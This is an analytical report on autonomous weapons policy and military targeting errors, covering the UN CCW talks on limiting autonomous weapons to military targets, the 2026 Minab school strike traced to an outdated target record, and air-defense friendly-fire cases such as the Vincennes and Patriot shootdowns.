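Several powerful states see no need for new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. In 2025 it joined ten other states, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

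There is a serious legal case for this position. Under article 52, a requisitioned truck full of soldiers can be as lawful a target as a tank. Suppose an officer knows that no civilian has used a stretch of road for weeks. A weapon that attacks any truck on that road for the next ten minutes may endanger fewer civilians than one that searches for tanks all day in a suburb. A rule based only on the category of target would forbid the attack on the road and allow the one in the suburb.

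The limit also has a military drawback. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and after that a drone that may not choose trucks or soldiers by itself is useless against them. An army whose enemy fights on foot and from pickup trucks would get little use from the autonomous weapons still allowed. Russia went further at the September meeting and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

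The ICRC agrees that existing law is strict, and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons, so each would review its weapons by its own standard. A treaty would set a common standard. The attack on the truck is safe only if the officer is right that the road is empty and it stays empty for ten minutes. A rule based on the category of target gives civilians some protection when the officer is wrong.

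The history of landmines supports the ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. States first restricted mines under a 1980 protocol, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. In 1997, most states banned mines that a person sets off, but mines aimed at vehicles remained legal. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine that reacts to pressure cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while a camera with good software sometimes can. Still, states tried relying on careful use for 17 years before most of them gave up on it. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. The same reluctance now hinders a ban on such autonomous weapons.

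The limit is therefore a poor guide to which attacks are lawful, since it forbids some lawful attacks and allows some unlawful ones. It makes more sense as a safeguard against overconfident officers, and its value depends on how often they are wrong about the road.

### The clause in the UN talks

States have discussed the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a list of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text during the talks.

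The text before delegations in early 2025 contained a clause restricting the use of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36 (2025), a British organization that campaigns on weapons, read the clause as a response to the problems that weapons aimed at people create for the rule of distinction. The ICRC cites the May 12 version as still containing the restriction. By December 18 the wording had changed, and the clause in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called on states to limit autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

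Additional Protocol I has categories for "military objectives" and "civilian objects", but not for "military objects". The phrase could mean objects that are military by nature, which is how the ICRC seems to read it. It could also mean any object that counts as a military objective, including the requisitioned truck. On that broader reading, the clause adds nothing to article 52's rules on objects. Both readings appear to leave people out as targets without banning weapons that attack them. The clause was one of several measures that states "should" take, so it was not a firm obligation.

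*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists the main changes the chair pointed out to observers in January. The list does not include the switch to "military objects". Some observers asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people.

The draft report of July 2026 contained neither that ban nor the restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature. In August the ICRC asked states to restore the restriction in a single sentence. It also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that use a target profile representing a person or that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It still called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

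Campaigners had to choose between improving the text and protecting what was left of it. Human Rights Watch said in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, that a ban on targeting people could wait for the negotiations. It urged states to keep the existing elements, including a general provision for restricting the type of target. That provision is much weaker than the lost clause, because a state could satisfy it by naming trucks as the type.

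The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) presented the result as an agreement on the basic elements among all 128 parties to the convention. These elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgment, and set out measures on risk and accountability. The chair's summary of them at the United Nations the following week included no rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature and no ban on targeting people. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, so the group probably did not restore the restriction.

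Some states agreed to the report only on conditions that weakened it further. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist also reports that by the middle of the conference, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step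 forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Two more years of talks are unlikely to bring the clause back. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules in these talks, while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Together, these patterns hindered the mutual concessions that a consensus rule would normally encourage, and the new mandate keeps that rule.

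### A choice by category

A state could still adopt the limit on its own. Its officers would then make the contextual judgment once, in advance, for a whole category of targets. An officer might decide that any enemy missile launcher in a certain valley during the next hour is lawful to attack and worth destroying, and the weapon would only have to determine whether an object is a launcher. Identifying an object usually doesn't settle whether a force may attack it, but the limit covers only objects for which it nearly does. This makes it unusually well suited to dividing the work between machine perception and human judgment. However, it also removes the last person who might have caught a mistake, so the officer's judgment about launchers would not protect the village if the weapon mistook the water tanker for one.

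The limit's scope would also depend on what counts as choosing a category. The United Nations transcript includes an understanding on this point that the chair recorded before the expert group adopted its report. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category or class falls within the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The description appears to leave out a weapon that people send against a specific group of targets they have already identified, such as a particular formation. Tan's imaginary brigade did this when it sent drones after a formation of tanks, which had scattered by the time the drones arrived. If those drones fall outside the description, a limit on what autonomous weapons may target would not apply to them, even if the formation had consisted of trucks.

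## Checking that the target record is still true

A cruise missile aimed at a building flies to a set of coordinates and hits whatever is there. The officer who approves the strike relies on a record of what is there, which analysts may have written years earlier. A building's use and legal status can change in that time, so someone has to check before the strike that the record is still true.

### How a building enters the database

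Analysts do most of this work in peacetime. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) works out what a site is and gives it a code, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies and studies satellite images. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defense official said that specialists designate a building years in advance, under layers of oversight, but that it may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has built its target list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize it.

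The official entries are in MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Bloomberg reported these details in a June 2026 investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also carried and which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

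Validation does not solve this problem. If an entry reads "naval facility," the board can decide that a naval facility is a lawful and useful target, but it doesn't check whether the building is one. Only vetting, which is optional, tests the intelligence behind the entry.

As a second safeguard, staff compare proposed targets with the no-strike list. A place stays on that list unless it loses its protection, for instance if enemy troops fight from it. (A separate restricted list holds valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions.) But if analysts compile the no-strike list from the same old records as the target list, a school recorded as a barracks will be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list, so the comparison will show no conflict. The comparison is more useful when the no-strike entries come from a different source, such as a school register or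 a commercial map.

The US military expects intelligence officers to update old DIA data with newer images, according to The New York Times (2026). Albergotti writes that reviewers also check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They commonly send anything odd for closer examination with computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software staff use to develop targets also displays alerts when intelligence needs to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

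### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and its building had once been part of the base.

Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, republished in The Business Standard). Amnesty International (2026) describes a satellite image from December 1, 2025, less than three months before the strike, that shows people in front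 of the walled-off school.

An American analyst had noticed the changes long before that and, according to the June investigation, recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Most accounts say the military had listed the building as a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that the military had apparently listed it as a factory.

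Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, so reviewers had more to check. Commanders saw warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but bypassed them and approved the strikes, three sources told CNN. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

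The bombing of Iran began at 9:45 that morning. The school announced that it was closing, and teachers started calling parents, many of whom say they had half an hour or less to get there. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, but a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, said some of the children who survived the first missile took shelter in the prayer room, which the second missile then hit.

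The death toll is still uncertain. Reports in March mostly used an Iranian figure of at least 175, and Iranian state media have given figures as high as 182. In April the county prosecutor revised the official total down to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and the fetus of a pregnant woman. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

### What the inquiries have found

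The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data that labeled the school a military target. Investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a higher-level inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

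That general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Cohen. On May 19 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also conceded that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that there might never be a conclusive report. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, when O'Connor reviewed the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

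Accounts of the software's role have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti went further, arguing that AI would probably not have made it, since software could have compared the images or found the school through an internet search. Bloomberg published a second investigation in September, and reports of it gave the software a larger role in the error. Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials familiar with the inquiry blamed compressed timelines, heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence and the misclassification of the site, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

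Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a general who once led Central Command and retired from the army in 2011, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion rather than a finding.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed it as military. In that case, people made the original mistake, the software worked as designed, and an officer gave the order. The software would still have brought the false entry to that officer faster and made it less likely that anyone looked at the building before the order.

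Without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on September 14 that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). This is a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the crime in the case of the school was launching an indiscriminate attack. Shalev adds that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

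An honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, so what commanders knew matters a great deal. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the US military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes the stronger argument that the failure was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. If CNN's later report about the warnings is right, it supports that view, because a commander who might be blameless for relying on a false record has a reason to check it once warned that it may be false.

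### Why a human decision did not help

The strike complicates proposals to let machines perceive and people judge. A person had correctly identified the school seven years earlier and, as far as anyone knows, a human officer approved the strike. The information was lost between those two steps, so the officer applied the law to a naval facility that no longer existed. Because the entry listed the site as military, the officer never applied the presumption that a school is civilian.

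Something similar happened in 1999, without any AI. The CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin."

In a long chain of specialists, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked that the target record is still true. Software makes this worse if its output looks like a new check. An officer who sees a site in the database and then sees it among Maven's recommendations may think that two sources agree, when the recommendation only repeats the database entry.

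The people at the end could still have done something. They couldn't see the school in the record, but according to CNN they could see that the intelligence was old. Deciding whether old information is good enough for an attack is a judgment about perception, so it doesn't fall neatly on either side of the proposed division. A machine can report that an image is seven years old, but whether that is too old depends on what else might be there, how much the target matters and how long it would take to look again. In the Minab case, people made that judgment, and they seem to have made it badly.

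The case is also a poor argument against using machines for perception. Albergotti plausibly argues that software could have noticed the walls and entrances, since they were visible from space. The mistake would have been harder to make if a machine had compared the images and someone had been required to act on the result.

### What a check would have cost

Someone could have caught the error at any of five handoffs. Investigators have not published how long these checks take, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

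| Handoff | Check | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the site to the database, after 2016 | Compare a new satellite image with the old one | Minutes of an analyst's time in peacetime |
| From the 2019 note to the database | Send the note to whoever maintains the entry | Minutes by hand, or years to link the systems |
| From the DIA to Central Command | Require a recent image or ask for vetting | Minutes to hours per target |
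| From planners to the final reviewers | Compare images again and search public sources | Minutes per target, for many targets at once |
| From the reviewers to the commander | Hold back any target with an unresolved warning | Little staff time, but fewer targets on the first day |

The easiest opportunity to correct the entry was in 2019, because an analyst had already done the difficult part. Updating it then would have protected the school in any later war. But this check depended on a particular person noticing and on the note reaching the right person. Requiring a recent image before any strike is the better safeguard, because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed anything in 2019.

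It also takes more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff has 1,000 targets to check and each check takes half an hour. That is 500 hours of work, or 25 hours for each of 20 analysts. If they start the day before the war, they will not finish in time, and more targets will follow. US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor.

Much of this time pressure was avoidable. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and a building, unlike a missile launcher on a truck, will still be there next week. Surprise is a good reason to attack a naval base on the first day, because the enemy will disperse its crews and boats after the first strikes, but it is not a good reason to attack every building on the block. The Business Standard reported that satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along about 325 meters,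 so commanders could have left out the school and still struck the rest of the compound.

It remains unclear whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017.

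### The civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had started to build a workforce that might have made these checks. In 2022 it launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including closer analysis of the risks and real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

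Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who advised the program, called the Minab strike a failure of basic targeting standards. He told Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the images and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start." By that standard, a targeter has to keep checking a place after another agency has declared it an enemy site.

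Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That is likely in general but less certain for Minab, because the entry was already wrong in 2019 and stayed wrong throughout the program's three years. Still, the program was new, and nobody was preparing to strike the school then. A team of ten mapping civilians around first-day targets would have had a fair chance of finding a school with its own website, and one person would have had a much smaller one.

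### What Central Command has changed

After a strike, staff normally assess the damage in three stages. Central Command had the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which DIA analysts usually go through all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. One US official defended this, saying that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. A source told CNN that they could have. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not easily learn from them.

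Central Command eventually changed its procedures, according to a September Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the review of planned targets before commanders authorize a strike.

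Software could make it practical to recheck every target. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets have become civilian. The software flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, which makes about 59 flags. At half an hour each, 20 analysts could examine all the flagged targets in an hour and a half, instead of spending 25 hours on the full list. However, one civilian building would get no flag, and analysts might look at it less carefully than before because the software had found nothing wrong.

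Maven also cannot correct the official databases by itself. If it flags a school that the database lists as a naval facility, the entry stays wrong until somebody edits it. The analyst's note in 2019 had the same limitation. But staff plan strikes in Maven, so they are more likely to see the flag, provided commanders don't bypass it as they reportedly bypassed the warnings in February.

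## Telling friend from foe

Combat identification is the work of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. An attacker can take years to find out what a building is, but a warship's crew may have five minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, and usually nobody on board can see it. Air-defense crews have therefore relied on machines for this work since the Second World War. After the worst mistakes, investigators compared what the equipment had recorded with what people had believed. Their reports are some of the best evidence on how machine perception and human judgment work together under pressure.

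### A coded question and a coded reply

The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship, fighter or ground station transmits a coded question by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft being checked replies automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), an inquiry summary, describes five IFF modes that can work together or separately.

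| Mode | Users | What a reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military, unencrypted | The aircraft is using a code assigned for the mission, or has copied one |
| 2 | Military, unencrypted | The aircraft is using a code that identifies it or its unit |
| 3 | Military and civilian | The crew has entered this code, usually on instructions from air traffic control |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | The aircraft holds the right secret key |
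| 5 | Military, with newer encryption | The same as Mode 4, and the reply can add the aircraft's identity and position |

Only a transponder with the right key can reply correctly to an encrypted signal, so a correct reply is strong evidence of a friend. NATO forces have moved from Mode 4 to Mode 5, which is harder to imitate.

A missing or incorrect reply proves much less than a correct one. Enemy aircraft will not reply correctly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong key will also fail to do so. Airliners answer in Mode 3, but an attacker can also transmit a civilian code. Civilians in a car have no device to identify them as civilians. Armed forces built IFF to prevent friendly fire, and it does far less to protect anyone else.

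Identification friend or foe (IFF) is cooperative, because the target takes part by replying to a signal. When no reply comes, crews use non-cooperative identification. They study the object's radar signature, speed, height and flight path, listen for emissions from its own radar, or look at it. Software that finds missile launchers in drone video relies entirely on non-cooperative identification.

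### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

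The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Throughout that time, Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian Mode 3 code.

An operator at a separate IFF console also saw a Mode 2 code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply was probably real but came from another aircraft. The operator had set the console to listen at the distance of the airfield, and the setting stayed there as the airliner moved. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a reply from a military plane on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screen.

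A second error followed when an enlisted sailor, sure that the aircraft was an F-14, kept reporting that it was descending toward the ship, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the display directly in front of them. Aegis showed the airliner at 12,950 feet and climbing when the first missile left the ship, but the ship's later report put it at 7,800 feet and descending. Two medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment," in which a person convinced of a story rejects data that contradict it.

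Other checks failed. A sailor checked the published schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship sent repeated warnings. Those on the military distress frequency, which airliners do not monitor, addressed an Iranian fighter, and those on the civilian one addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed. The captain took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility.

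The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably changed nothing. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile," and Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

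If Crowe was right, better identification would have helped only by proving that the aircraft was civilian, which a Mode 3 code could not do. The crew of a ship that seems to be under attack has some excuse for presuming an aircraft hostile until it is proven civilian. An officer looking at an unidentified truck beside a village must legally presume that it is civilian and therefore not a target.

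### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force's accident investigation found that the F-15s got no reply in Mode 1 because the helicopters were using the code for flights in Turkey instead of the one for the zone. The lead pilot reported a brief friendly reply in Mode 4, followed by silence. Investigators never fully explained this.

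The pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, Soviet-built gunships that Iraq also flew. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds than usual. The wingman radioed "Tally two," meaning only that two helicopters were in sight, and the leader took this as agreement. The crew of a radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters.

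The machine's error here was a missing reply. The pilots made the positive identification themselves, from close range and in daylight, but the missing reply had already primed them to expect an enemy. Such priming can undermine a common answer to doubts about software, which is to have a person look at the target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defense missile system whose software classifies objects mainly by how they fly. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

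On March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile because its descent met the criteria for one. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence found that the criteria were far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

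The Tornado's transponder passed a check on the ground but later failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. British procedures covered flying with a failed transponder, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. Mode 1 might have provided another way to identify the jet, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made the codes harder to get and left the battery's crew without the wider picture of the airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the battery's crew had acted within the rules and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

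According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at under ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little chance to investigate, but the British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the result in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor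 searched for a missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

The safeguard failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the interceptor after launch, but Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's own investigators had criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question."

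The Army had also had warnings. In the 1991 Gulf War, signals from jammers, airport radars and other equipment gave Patriot false targets, and units switched from automatic to manual firing, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Hawley described the dangers of relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But Patriot officers then spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills the officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied."

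### What changed after Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air-defense systems, and giving Patriot operators more control through new software, displays and training.

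The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including further research into how the Tornado's IFF equipment could fail. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command added that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure, and that each aircraft should test its IFF with a control station after takeoff. By May 2004, Britain was carrying out these recommendations.

The most immediate American change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its authorization, even in self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. They protect friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery gets permission to fire. The rest of that campaign did not test the new rule, because no more ballistic missiles arrived and Patriot fired no more missiles.

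The Army also revised the software, added oversight to the firing decision, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the new software and a new command center. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that operators left their posts before they became truly proficient.

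### The Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser had mistaken the two jets for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning and that operators who had just come on shift did not know it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the people on watch were unsure which identification functions were working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The Navy's 152-page report also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed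 equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes and also uses Aegis. The Vincennes crew misread equipment that mostly worked in 1988, while the Gettysburg crew did not know in 2024 that part of their equipment was faulty. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire were mistaken about what the output of their identification equipment meant.

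### Friendly fire in the Iran war

During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). About a month later, an Iranian missile hit a jet flown by one of the pilots who had ejected over Kuwait (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*).

On December 4, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, attributing the loss to "incorrect targeting" based on a preliminary assessment (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is under way, so it is too early to say whether a transponder,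 a radar operator or a pilot was at fault.

Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that IBCS, a US command system that combines data from many radars, would probably have prevented the Kuwaiti shootdowns. This is plausible, since a poor shared air picture contributed to the loss of the Tornado. But the article promotes the system, and whether IBCS would have helped depends on what went wrong in Kuwait. A network can also spread a mistaken identification to more units.

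The Pentagon has dropped the term "friendly fire" and will instead use "incorrect targeting" for attacks on US or allied forces by their own side, Toropin reports. That definition does not cover the strike on the school in Minab.

### What carries over to image classifiers

The record is better than a list of disasters suggests. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of these missiles caused any damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Mistakes were extremely rare relative to those observations, but two of the 11 US Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. Mistakes made up such a large share of engagements because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy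 missiles. IFF must have saved many friendly aircraft, though nobody can count them.

The cases also show that "trust the software" and "trust your judgment" are both bad rules. The Vincennes inquiry found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis, whereas the Tornado's crew died because soldiers believed the Patriot display. In each case, a source with different faults could have helped, such as the altitude reading on the Vincennes or a wider picture of the airspace for the Patriot crew. A drone analyst who checks a label by looking at the same blurred image the label was based on learns much less.

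In the Mode 2 error, the operator attached a correct reading to the wrong aircraft. Image recognition software could make a very similar error. It could correctly identify a launcher that then drives under some trees, and attach the label to a water tanker that comes out. Testing the classifier's accuracy on single images would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would have identified the launcher correctly.

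Categories can also be too broad. Developers might train a classifier on every type of launcher in the world so that it misses nothing, and then find that it flags local farm vehicles. The British board criticized the Patriot criteria for much the same problem, and its remedy of fitting the criteria to the known threat applies here too. However, a narrower classifier may miss a launcher that nobody knew the enemy had.

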